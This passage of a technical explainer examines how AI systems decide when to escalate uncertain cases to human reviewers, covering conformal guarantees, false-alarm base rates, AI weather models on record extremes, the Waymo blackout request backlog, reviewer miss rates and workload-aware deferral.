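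The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so it exceeds the chosen score with probability at most α. With 999 calibration cases and α = 1 percent, the engineer chooses the 990th smallest score. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, and for any distribution of outcomes.

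A river-forecasting system could escalate whenever the corrected limit is above the levee. If the river overtopped the levee on a day the system didn't escalate, it would also have exceeded the limit, so such misses would occur on at most 1 percent of days. That still allows up to three or four misses a year. A target of one day in 10,000 needs at least 9,999 calibration days, or about 27 years. With fewer, the corrected limit is infinite and the system escalates every day.

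Pasche and colleagues extend the method to such targets by fitting a generalized Pareto curve to the largest calibration scores. Because the extrapolated limit may be too low, they use the upper end of a confidence interval for it. If scores exceed the true limit with probability α₁ and the interval misses that limit with probability α₂, the guarantee holds when

(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) ≥ 1 − α

Setting both to α/2 is enough. In simulations and in one-day-ahead forecasts of river flow, this improved on the standard method, whose intervals were either infinite or too narrow. However, the proof assumes an accurate confidence interval, which depends on how well the fitted curve describes peaks larger than any in the data.

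Conformal risk control extends the guarantee to other losses. According to *NL2RCtrl* (2026), the loss must lie between 0 and 1 and must never rise as the rule gets more cautious. The method picks the least cautious setting whose average calibration loss, slightly corrected for sample size, stays below the target. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) gives the example of limiting a miss rate. An engineer could calibrate an escalation threshold on dangerous cases alone, choosing it so that

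(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

A 5 percent limit on the miss rate requires at least 19 known dangerous cases, even if none are missed, and a 0.1 percent limit requires at least 999. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) goes further and controls the average loss over the worst few percent of cases, but it also needs exchangeable data.

### What the guarantee leaves out

All these guarantees hold only on average. Pasche and colleagues point out that the true error rate varies with the calibration set. With 999 calibration cases and a 1 percent target, it lies between about 0.7 and 1.3 percent for roughly two-thirds of calibration sets. The guarantees also average over inputs, so if one input in a thousand is unfamiliar, a system can fail on all of these and still meet a 1 percent limit.

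A guarantee that holds on average across all cases may also not hold for the cases a system keeps. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* builds a set of plausible labels for each case and hands the case over if the set contains more than one label. Suppose the sets contain the true label 95 percent of the time and the system keeps half the cases. If all the sets that miss the true label are in that half, the model is wrong on 10 percent of the cases that nobody reviews.

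When deployment brings a new kind of input, exchangeability fails and the guarantee no longer applies. Engelke and colleagues point out that regions without data provide no information, so any guarantee there needs extra assumptions. Some methods avoid assumptions about the inputs by adjusting caution after each observed loss. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, explain that this can hold the long-run average of bounded losses to a target. But such a method becomes more cautious only after a loss has occurred, which is too late if the first loss is disastrous.

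### A hundred dangerous cases in a million

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when dangerous cases are rare. Suppose 100 cases in a million are dangerous, and the detector flags 95 percent of them along with 5 percent of the harmless cases. It escalates 95 dangerous cases and 49,995 harmless ones, so about one escalation in 527 is dangerous.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. A dangerous case is 19 times as likely as a harmless one to trigger the alarm (95 percent against 5 percent), so an alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 19, from about 1 in 10,000 to only about 1 in 527.

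A stricter threshold reduces the workload but causes more misses. The table uses the detection rates given earlier for a detector with an area under the ROC curve of 0.99.

| False alarm rate | Dangerous cases caught | Total escalations | Escalations per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 50,090 | 527 |
| 1% | 83 | 10,082 | 121 |
| 0.1% | 58 | 1,058 | 18 |

The averages in the last column don't show how many reviews the final few catches require. Raising the false alarm rate from 1 to 5 percent catches 12 more dangerous cases and adds 40,008 reviews, or 3,334 for each extra catch. Under the cost rule, this is worthwhile only if a catch prevents a loss greater than the cost of 3,334 reviews, which may well be true for a catastrophic error. But the calculation assumes that reviewers can recognise the dangerous case among hundreds of harmless ones and can handle the extra work.

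A well-calibrated exceedance probability already includes the base rate, so an engineer can compare it directly with the threshold from the cost rule. An anomaly score leaves out the base rate, so even when only one familiar input in a thousand would score as high, the case may still be almost certainly harmless.

### Thresholds in AI agents

Agents take many actions in a row, and any of them could need escalating. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends updating the estimated chance of success at each step and escalating when it falls below a threshold, such as 0.9 for a medical agent or 0.5 for one that summarises content. Under the simple cost rule, those thresholds mean that an error costs twice as much as a review in summarising and ten times as much in medicine, which seems low for a mistake that could injure a patient.

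Other designs use agreement between several models. In *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026), a study of content moderation, five agents judge each item and explain their decisions. The researchers set the agreement threshold in advance at four of the five agents, and used 200 calibration items to choose a second threshold for how similar the explanations must be. The system aims to predict where human annotators would disagree. Such disagreement is a sign that an item is contentious, but it doesn't show how much harm a wrong decision would do.

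If the designer sets no threshold, the model in effect uses its own. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight language models tasks such as predicting loan approvals and hotel cancellations, told them how accurate a simple prediction rule was on similar cases, and asked whether to act or escalate. They estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. It was about 53 percent for GPT-5-mini and 91 percent for the smaller GPT-5-nano, while two models tended to escalate even when the stated accuracy was near 100 percent. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. None of the eight was among the strongest models of 2026, so newer ones may behave differently.

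Some models made better decisions when told that an error was four times as bad as escalating, which means they should act only if they are more than 75 percent likely to be right. With this information and extra reasoning, GPT-5-mini chose correctly between acting and escalating 87 percent of the time, up from 65 percent. A small Qwen model fine-tuned to calculate whether to act or escalate made almost no mistakes when the prompt included the accuracy, even on a type of task absent from its training. Without that figure, it made up an estimate, and its score fell to about 84 percent.

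*LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts each computer task with a small, cheap agent and can hand it to a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, rather than to a person. Its score measures whether the small agent's internal state looks more like its past failures than its past successes. One threshold applies before the task starts and another at every step, and both are set at percentiles of past scores. If the target is to hand over half of all tasks and 20 percent are handed over at the start, the later checks must hand over (0.5 − 0.2)/0.8, or 37.5 percent, of the rest.

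A single high score triggers the hand-over, so the threshold for the later checks comes from the highest score in each past task. A threshold based on individual step scores would cause far too many escalations. If each step had an independent 10 percent chance of triggering an alarm, 88 percent of 20-step tasks would trigger at least one. After a hand-over, the small agent keeps scoring steps, and the strong model has to reconsider its next action if a score passes the 90th percentile of past step scores.

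With one small agent, the full system completed 73.7 percent of tasks, compared with 72.9 percent when Opus 5 did everything, and cost 19 percent less. Handing over the same share of tasks at random reduced completion to 61.7 percent. This is good evidence for escalation based on uncertainty, but the system's uncertainty score doesn't use the tail of a predictive distribution. The system also handed over 64 percent of tasks, which a stronger model may be able to handle but would overwhelm most human teams.

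A percentile doesn't measure risk, because a tenth of past scores fall in the top tenth whether every case was harmless or half were dangerous. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't measure whether the strong agent would succeed, so some hand-overs may add cost with little benefit.

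## When the rare cases are the ones that matter

A threshold based on costs sends the right cases to people only if the forecast is accurate where the harm is greatest. Accuracy there depends on how familiar the input is and how extreme the outcome turns out to be, and a single escalation score doesn't distinguish between them.

| Input | Outcome | Example | Heavy-tail signal | Could a reviewer help? |
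|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Ordinary | A wet week on a river with good gauges | Should be low, since any alarm is false | Rarely, because the forecast is already good |
| Familiar | Extreme | A huge flood-insurance claim | High and correct, but often just as high for ordinary cases | Seldom by predicting it, sometimes by limiting the damage |
| Unfamiliar | Ordinary | Eye scans from a new country that the model diagnoses correctly | High or low, depending on the model | Little on that case, though the verdict adds missing data |
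| Unfamiliar | Extreme | A cyclone stronger than any in the training data | May be low | Yes, with information the model lacks |

### Flood losses and a cracked dam

Suppose flood claims start at $10,000 and follow a Pareto distribution with ξ = 0.8. About one claim in 316 then exceeds $1 million, and together these claims make up 32 percent of the total amount claimed. If nothing in the insurer's data distinguishes the houses that will have such large claims, even a perfect model gives every house the same heavy tail. A trigger based on the tail index would then send either every policy to a reviewer or none. Reading each file wouldn't help, because the reviewer has no information beyond the data the model already uses. People can still make a useful decision about the whole portfolio, such as how much of the risk to pass on to a reinsurer.

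Suppose a dam upstream has cracked. Rainfall and gauge readings are normal, so the river model forecasts a peak of 4.0 metres with its usual narrow spread. A score for how unusual the inputs are also stays low. An inspector who has seen the crack knows that tomorrow's peak could be far higher. The model cannot predict a heavy tail here because neither its inputs nor its training data contain any sign of the danger.

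### Cyclones removed from the training data

Weather provides better evidence than invented examples because forecasters can check their predictions every day against what happened. Researchers can also run a controlled test of the worst combination, an event that is both severe and new to the model, by removing the strongest storms from the model's training data and then testing it on storms of that strength.

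In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet, a network that predicts the global atmosphere six hours ahead and then feeds each prediction back in to forecast further ahead. Its training data covered 1979 to 2015 and came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

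A cyclone is stronger when the pressure at its centre is lower. The researchers deleted every training sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. This removed a quarter of the data, so they made another set of the same size by deleting only samples without strong cyclones. Two more sets each lacked strong cyclones in one ocean region. They trained 25 networks, five on each of the five sets, and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, with pressures below 970 hPa.

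| Deleted from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, keeping all strong cyclones | About the same |
| Strong cyclones everywhere in the tropics | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones in the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic only | All the region's storms intensified, many to well below 970 hPa |

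Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem, because the networks trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the others at forecasting global weather, weaker cyclones and even the tracks of the Category 5 storms.

The spread of the forecasts didn't reveal the error either. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day, the researchers ran each of the five networks from 51 slightly different starting conditions, which gave 255 forecasts. When the training data included strong cyclones, almost all 255 forecasts reached Category 5, about a day late. When it excluded them, all 255 showed the storm weakening at first, and the pressure stayed above 980 hPa for the full five days. The estimated probability of a Category 5 storm was therefore zero. Sun and colleagues write that the model predicted a moderate Category 3 storm, "giving no signal that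 its forecast is inaccurate".

The same thing happened across all 20 storms. A few forecasts did reach 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

Comparing the input with tropical pressures in the training data might have caught some of these failures. The researchers started some forecasts a day after the storm's pressure had fallen below 988 hPa, so the input contained a lower tropical pressure than any in the training data, and the check would have flagged it. The check would have had to look at the tropics separately, because storms at higher latitudes often have pressures that low and were still in the training data. It would have found nothing in forecasts that started while the cyclone was weak.

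This experiment tested disagreement among ensemble members and provides little evidence about tail shape. FourCastNet outputs a single next state, not a predictive distribution, so the ensemble's spread came only from the different starting conditions and training runs. It is also an early AI weather model, which the researchers chose partly because training 25 copies of a newer one would have taken far more compute.

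### The dispute over record-breaking weather

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, April 2026) tested three newer AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, on real events and compared them with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It defined the records as the highest and lowest values from 1979 to 2017 for each land location and calendar month. In 2020 the weather broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind, counting each location and time separately.

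The AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES across all weather, but HRES was more accurate on record-breaking weather at almost every range, especially a few days ahead. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

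These AI models output a single value for each place and time, with no uncertainty estimate that could have triggered a review. Comparing their outputs would probably not have helped much, because the models tended to get the same events wrong.

The straight-line growth has another possible explanation. Suppose a temperature's departure from normal is the sum of a predictable part X and an independent unpredictable part, both normally distributed, and let s be the share of the variance that is predictable. The best single-value forecast is X. Among the days when the departure turns out to be y, the average forecast is

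average of X given y = s · y

so it falls short by (1 − s) · y. With s = 0.9, the forecast is on average 1 degree too low on days 10 degrees above normal, and 1.5 degrees too low on days 15 degrees above. The shortfall grows in a straight line even though this forecaster is perfect. It comes from selecting days by their outcome, the same problem that made the extremist look good on disasters.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Beyond the record*. GraphCast and similar models learn to predict something close to the average of the possible outcomes, which smooths out extremes. HRES simulates a single future, so it keeps them. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found that HRES forecasts records far more often than the AI models do. This helps HRES when an evaluation counts only actual records and hurts it when false alarms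 count heavily. According to the paper's analysis, the two kinds of model contain similar amounts of information. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same statistical correction to every model's forecasts and found the AI forecasts more informative in most settings, even at record levels.

Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this. HRES also stayed ahead when they used a measure that counts false alarms, and when they compared the models on events that were forecast to exceed the record. But they had judged most of the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against its own starting data. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the temperature comparison for 2020 using the same reference for every model, the AI models had smaller errors against ERA5 and HRES had smaller errors against its own data. HRES did better on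 the strength of record winds with either reference. The evidence that AI models generally fail on temperature records is therefore fairly weak, but the evidence on wind is stronger.

### Ensembles that do give a warning

An escalation system would use a model that outputs many possible futures. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles against the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on record-breaking heat, cold and wind over land in 2022. They scored the forecasts with the threshold-weighted CRPS, using the old record as the threshold. For forecasts two days ahead, the AI ensembles' scores were 18 to 34 percent better for heat and 34 to 41 percent better for cold. At ten days, the advantage for heat shrank to between 2 and 10 percent. Three of the four also did better on record wind at every forecast range, while the fourth, a small version of GenCast, did worse.

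The AI ensembles' advantage in forecasting heat grew when temperatures passed the record. When temperatures exceeded it by twice the local year-to-year variation, the ensembles' two-day forecasts scored 55 to 62 percent better. But it got that hot in only 28 combinations of place and time, and some of these were probably part of the same heatwave.

The forecasters with these better scores still gave inaccurate probabilities. The next table shows results for the occurrence condition of tail calibration at that extreme level, where a correct forecaster should have a value close to 1.

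| Ensemble, two days ahead | Forecast probability ÷ observed frequency |
|---|---|
| Physics-based | 8.31 |
| GenCast-mini | 2.52 |
| U-Cast | 2.22 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 0.68 |
| ArchesWeatherGen | 0.64 |

A forecasting office that planned its reviews around the physics-based ensemble's probabilities would expect about eight times as many of these events as occurred. Part of that excess may be an artefact, because the records came from ERA5. The AI models had trained on ERA5, and its climate differs slightly from the physics model's.

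At the record itself, about 99 percent of the gain for WeatherNext 2, a Google model, came from assigning a lower probability than the physics-based ensemble did to heat records that didn't happen. It was no better on the records that did happen, so using it for escalation would probably save reviewers time without catching more heatwaves. But two units beyond the cold record, WeatherNext 2 roughly halved the average error on the events that occurred, from 0.74 to 0.38 degrees.

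Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) reported a more favourable result for heat in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*. In their comparison, the AI ensembles missed fewer records than the European Centre's ensemble and were better calibrated in the tail, even after the physics-based forecasts were statistically corrected. The results also held against weather station data, so the choice of reference data is less likely to explain them.

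Stated uncertainty can therefore give useful warning of some unprecedented weather. The studies scored the probabilities of passing fixed levels, so they support using those probabilities to trigger escalation. They didn't test whether a heavier tail, at the same width, would have signalled the record-breaking events.

### Hurricane Melissa

The strongest success so far is in hurricane forecasting. In August 2026, Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) announced a *Nature* paper about a model that predicts a cyclone's track, strength and wind structure. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain that had previously taken about a decade. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that by September the company's model had the most accurate track forecasts of the 2026 season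 in both the Atlantic and the Pacific, ahead of those from the US National Hurricane Center.

In 2025 the model helped the Center predict that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and hit Jamaica, so that it could warn people. According to Hunt (*Ask a Scientist*, 2026), the model forecast with high confidence that Melissa would grow from Category 1 to Category 5. This was a narrow forecast of an extreme outcome, and it was correct. A system that escalated only wide or heavy-tailed forecasts could have failed to escalate this one, whereas a system that used the probability of winds reaching Category 5 would have escalated it.

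Google DeepMind has since increased the number of simulated futures per cyclone from 50 to 1,000, which makes a rare outcome more likely to appear in at least one of them. If the model gives an outcome a 1 percent chance, the probability that none of M simulations contains it is 0.99^M. That is 61 percent with 50 simulations and about 0.004 percent with 1,000. For an outcome with a 0.1 percent chance, the figures are 95 and 37 percent. But more simulations can't reveal outcomes the model is unable to produce. The FourCastNet versions trained without strong cyclones produced thousands of forecasts of Category 5 storms, and none of them reached the observed lows.

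Some leading models still forecast cyclone strength poorly. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three AI ensembles on 178 cyclones. For about 90 percent of the 41 storms they could score in 2025, the model behind WeatherNext 2 gave the storm's true position a higher probability than the European Centre's ensemble did. It also placed the strongest winds more accurately, but it underestimated their speed, and its spread didn't match its errors. An alarm set at a damaging wind speed would therefore go off too rarely, although in the right places. The test included only known cyclones, so it doesn't show how often the models would forecast a storm that never forms.

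### Similar storms elsewhere

The failed FourCastNet forecasts and the successful hurricane forecasts are compatible, because the models learned from different storms. DeepMind's hurricane model trained on the recorded tracks and strengths of nearly 5,000 cyclones as well as on global weather data. Chalumeau and colleagues note that ERA5 understates cyclones' peak winds, so a network that learns mainly from ERA5 has few examples of storms at full strength. This may explain part of the difference between the hurricane model and WeatherNext 2, though the two haven't been compared in a controlled test.

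Networks can sometimes forecast extremes that are missing from one region's training data if the data include similar extremes elsewhere. When Sun and colleagues removed only the strong Western Pacific cyclones from the training data, the networks forecast 3 of the region's 13 Category 5 storms about as well as networks trained on all the data. They had apparently learned from strong cyclones in other oceans. Deep storms at higher latitudes did not help, because different physical processes drive them. GraphCast also predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, possibly because it had learned from similar extremes in other regions.

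A local record can therefore resemble events in a global model's training data. Most of the records in the 2026 comparisons may have been of this kind, so the comparisons may have tested extreme outcomes more than unfamiliar inputs. None of the comparisons removed a class of extremes from the training data and retrained a modern ensemble. That experiment would show whether a model trained to output a full distribution at least widens its forecast when an input is unlike its training data.

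Until someone runs it, an operator can't tell from a forecast's confidence whether the forecast is right. The hurricane model on Melissa and the altered FourCastNet on Lee were both confident, but only the hurricane model was right. Information from outside the model is more useful, such as whether the training data include comparable storms of the same physical type. Zhang and colleagues recommend running physics-based and AI forecasts in parallel. A large disagreement between them would be a sensible reason to call a forecaster, since the physics-based model doesn't depend on past examples of similar storms.

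### Why fixing known driving problems may not be enough

The rare dangers on a road include a mattress falling from a lorry, a horse on a motorway and a police officer whose gestures contradict the traffic light. These differ so much that experience with one does little to prepare a self-driving car for another. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of automated vehicles, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that developers may be unable to make these vehicles acceptably safe by driving them and fixing each failure as it occurs. His "heavy tail" refers to how many kinds of surprise exist and how rare each one is, not to the tail of a single forecast.

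Suppose two fleets each meet a dangerous surprise once per 100,000 miles. The first faces 20 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 2 million miles, and the second faces 200,000 kinds, each occurring once in 20 billion miles. Over 20 million miles, each fleet can expect about 200 surprises. Engineers then perfectly fix every kind they saw. In the first fleet, they will almost certainly have seen all 20 kinds, so the fixes remove nearly all the risk. In the second, nearly every surprise is of a different kind, so about 200 fixes remove only 0.1 percent of the risk.

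Engineers can estimate which situation they are in. If kind i occurs at rate λᵢ per mile and surprises arrive independently, the chance of not seeing it in T miles is e^(−λᵢT). The expected rate of surprises from kinds not yet seen is

remaining rate = Σ λᵢ · e^(−λᵢT)

The expected number of kinds seen exactly once is Σ λᵢT · e^(−λᵢT), which is T times the same sum. So dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the miles driven estimates the remaining rate. This is a form of the Good–Turing estimate, which statisticians also use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. Almost no kind appears only once in the first fleet, but almost all do in the second.

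The estimate assumes that the roads stay the same and that cars encounter surprises independently. A blackout that turns off traffic lights across a city, as in San Francisco in December 2025, breaks the second assumption because it puts many cars in the same rare situation at once.

A car in the second fleet needs to recognise that a situation is strange without having seen one like it before, and most uncertainty scores do this poorly when the difference is subtle. If the car does recognise it, a person can help only if there is enough time. A remote operator can guide a car that has stopped at an unclear junction, but in the second before a mattress lands, only an automatic response such as braking is fast enough.

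### When abstaining widens the gap between groups

Rare cases can also come from particular groups of people. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Erik Jones, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) studied classifiers that abstain when their confidence is low. On five image and text datasets, abstaining raised average accuracy but often widened the accuracy gap between groups. For some groups, the classifier became less accurate on the cases it still classified as it abstained more.

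The explanation lies in how confident the classifier is when it is wrong. Give each prediction a margin m, whose size is the confidence and whose sign is positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. If the system keeps only predictions with a confidence above τ, its accuracy on them is

P(m > τ) / [P(m > τ) + P(m < −τ)]

Suppose margins follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in each of two groups. The large group has 95 percent of the cases and 90 percent accuracy without abstention. The small group has 5 percent of the cases and 40 percent accuracy.

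| Confidence needed (τ) | Accuracy, everyone | Accuracy, large group | Accuracy, small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% | 90% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 95% | 36% |
| 1 | 96% | 98% | 32% |
| 2 | 99% | 99.8% | 23% |

In the large group, wrong answers tend to have low confidence, so a threshold of τ = 1 removes 89 percent of them but only 32 percent of the right answers. In the small group, wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than right ones, and the same threshold removes 62 percent of the wrong answers and 74 percent of the right ones. About half of the remaining errors are then in the small group, but a manager who watches only overall accuracy would see steady improvement. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues prove that for normal and similar distributions, accuracy rises with abstention if it starts above one half and falls if it starts below.

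A group can start that low when the classifier relies on a shortcut. In one of the collections, most waterbirds appear against water and most land birds against land, so a network can learn to recognise the background and then be confidently wrong about a waterbird photographed in a forest. The study used classifiers' confidence, so it applies to uncertainty-based escalation in general. A regression model could fail in the same way if it gave narrow forecasts for a group whose outcomes it predicts badly.

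Lowering the threshold for the small group would send more of its cases to people, but it wouldn't make the model's confidence informative. The researchers had more success with a training method that minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst. This brought the groups' accuracies close together before the model abstained on any cases, and abstaining then improved accuracy in every group. The method requires a group label for each training case, so it can't protect groups that haven't been labelled.

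## Human reviewers: capacity, fatigue and simultaneous requests

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, had 829 driverless cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. The cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first sent a request for a remote employee to confirm that it was safe to cross. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, that a spike in requests created a backlog, and that the delays added to the congestion.

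According to the timeline Waymo (2026) later gave the state's utilities regulator, the cars had no notable trouble with the dark signals for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual volume and answers slowed. Waymo had designed the cars to wait for an answer, so some stayed at the intersections. At 5:46 pm the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was keeping a fire truck from a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo suspended the service about ten minutes later.

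Between noon and 11 pm, the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. More than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself. Some had causes other than the backlog, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the backlog's effect.

Waymo has not said that a tail estimate triggers these requests. The case is therefore evidence about escalation in general, especially about what happens when many systems become uncertain at once for the same reason.

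The company said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. An alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives every car there the context it lacked, so one human decision can replace hundreds of identical requests.

### Criticism and inquiries

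Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, said this was not a rare event, because "California loses power all the time" (Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025)). In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Cummings called for backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, and Philip Koopman said regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake.

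In January 2026, Waymo's lawyer called the number of stalled cars a trade secret (SFist, *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing*, 2026), but the company disclosed its count of stops later that month. At a city hearing in March, officials said emergency dispatchers had called Waymo's hotline 31 times and responders had spent 53 minutes on hold at least once (KTVU, *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*). Waymo acknowledged it had not performed well.

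Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars worldwide, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is about one for every 43 cars, which may be plenty on an ordinary day. Outsiders can't check this, because all seven companies questioned for the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* refused to say how often their staff intervene.

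The cause remains unclear. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that the cars lost their cellular connection, while Waymo attributes the problem to the number of requests. Extra staff would help with a backlog but not with a lost connection.

California's new rules give companies 30 seconds to answer calls from first responders and two minutes to order their cars out of an emergency zone (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Companies must also report immobilised cars and state whether several stopped at once. But a car counts as immobilised only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it away (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). Most of the December stops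 would not have counted, because the cars eventually drove on.

Waymo's cars also stalled in the crowds on 4 July 2026 and on flooded streets that November. It is unclear from the reports whether a backlog of requests contributed. The floods show a limit of the December fix, since a blackout marker doesn't help with water on the road.

### How a queue grows

Suppose a team can answer 60 requests a minute and normally receives 20. A shared problem raises arrivals to 200 a minute. The queue then grows by 140 a minute:

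requests waiting after t minutes = (200 − 60) · t

After 30 minutes, 4,200 requests are waiting. At 60 answers a minute, a new request will wait 70 minutes if the team works in order of arrival. If arrivals then return to 20 a minute, the team can reduce the queue by only 40 a minute and needs another 105 minutes to clear it. (A robotaxi queue can't grow this long, because a waiting car doesn't send a second request, but it may block a road.)

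The team had seemed generously staffed on past evidence. If 1,000 cars each had an independent 2 percent chance of asking for help in any minute, there would be 20 requests on average, with a standard deviation of 4.4. Sixty requests would be nine standard deviations above the average and would practically never happen. But the requests aren't independent in a blackout, which can make many cars ask at once. The number of requests per minute therefore has a tail of its own, and records of ordinary days contain little information about it.

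A better detector of unfamiliar inputs can make a surge in requests worse. The distance-aware classifier correctly treated social media posts as unfamiliar, but it would have sent 98 or 99 percent of them to people, and a team sized for film reviews couldn't have handled that many.

The order in which the team answers requests also matters. Suppose 10 of the 200 requests a minute are urgent. If the team answers those first, the urgent requests hardly wait, though the queue of other requests still grows by 140 a minute. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suspected that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays even longer than a shortage of staff would. Some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so the most useful car to help first might not have been the most uncertain one. An escalation score measures uncertainty or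 expected loss, not the harm caused by waiting.

### What the system does while it waits

The cost rule for handing over a case needs another term when the reviewer is busy. The system should wait for a review only if

expected saving from the review > cost of review + cost of the delay

Suppose a review prevents 50 units of loss on average, the review itself adds 2 units, and each minute of waiting adds 1. Waiting is then worthwhile for up to 48 minutes. If the queue is 70 minutes long, the system would do better to take a default action that the designers chose in advance.

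By default, a bank can hold a suspicious payment and a river agency can issue a precautionary warning. A safe default is harder to choose for a car. Smith distinguishes a car that keeps moving safely or reaches a safe stop from one that pauses in a lane where a human driver would not. Several companies told Senator Markey's office that their cars often pull over if they can't reach remote staff in time, but the office points out that this assumes the car can pull over without help. While one stopped car is a nuisance, a few hundred can close a district to ambulances, so designers have to test a default action with the whole fleet taking it at once.

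The alternative is to raise the escalation threshold as the queue grows, so that the model decides more cases itself. This shortens the wait, but it gives the model more authority during an event that may be unlike its training data.

### Reviewers miss rare targets

A reviewer who answers promptly may still overlook a dangerous case, especially if nearly every case is harmless. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 percent when one image in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

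Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30 percent of these cancers, compared with 12 percent when they read the same images as a separate set in which half showed cancer.

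This makes a sensitive alarm less useful. In the earlier example with 100 dangerous cases in a million, the loosest threshold escalated 50,090 cases, including 95 dangerous ones, and the strictest escalated 1,058, including 58 dangerous ones. If reviewers miss 30 percent of the dangerous cases in the first group and 20 percent in the second, they find about 66 and 46. The looser threshold's advantage shrinks from 37 cases to 20, and it requires about 49,000 more reviews. Reviewers might miss more than 30 percent, because dangerous cases make up only 0.2 percent of the first group, which makes them far rarer than any target in the 2005 experiment.

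These were visual searches, and a hydrologist who reads a forecast may behave differently. But a team can measure its own miss rate by mixing known dangerous cases in with ordinary ones, as Evans and colleagues did. Practice may also lower that rate. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that short sessions with frequent targets and full feedback helped people stay alert to rare targets afterwards.

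### Deferral that accounts for workload and fatigue

Most methods for learning to defer assume that the expert is always available and equally reliable all day. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) drops the first assumption. In its method, DeCCaF, a classifier estimates the chance of fraud, and a second model estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about each case. A solver then divides a batch of cases between the classifier and the analysts to minimize the total expected cost of errors without exceeding any analyst's workload limit.

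Suppose an analyst has time for one more case. On a $100 payment, the model has a 40 percent chance of error and the analyst has a 10 percent chance, so a review saves $30 on average. On a $10,000 payment, the model has a 5 percent chance of error and the analyst has a 2 percent chance, so a review saves $300 on average. The analyst should get the second case, although the model is far more uncertain about the first.

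DeCCaF needs only one analyst's answer for each training case, and analysts' workload limits can change from day to day without retraining. In tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4 percent compared with other methods.

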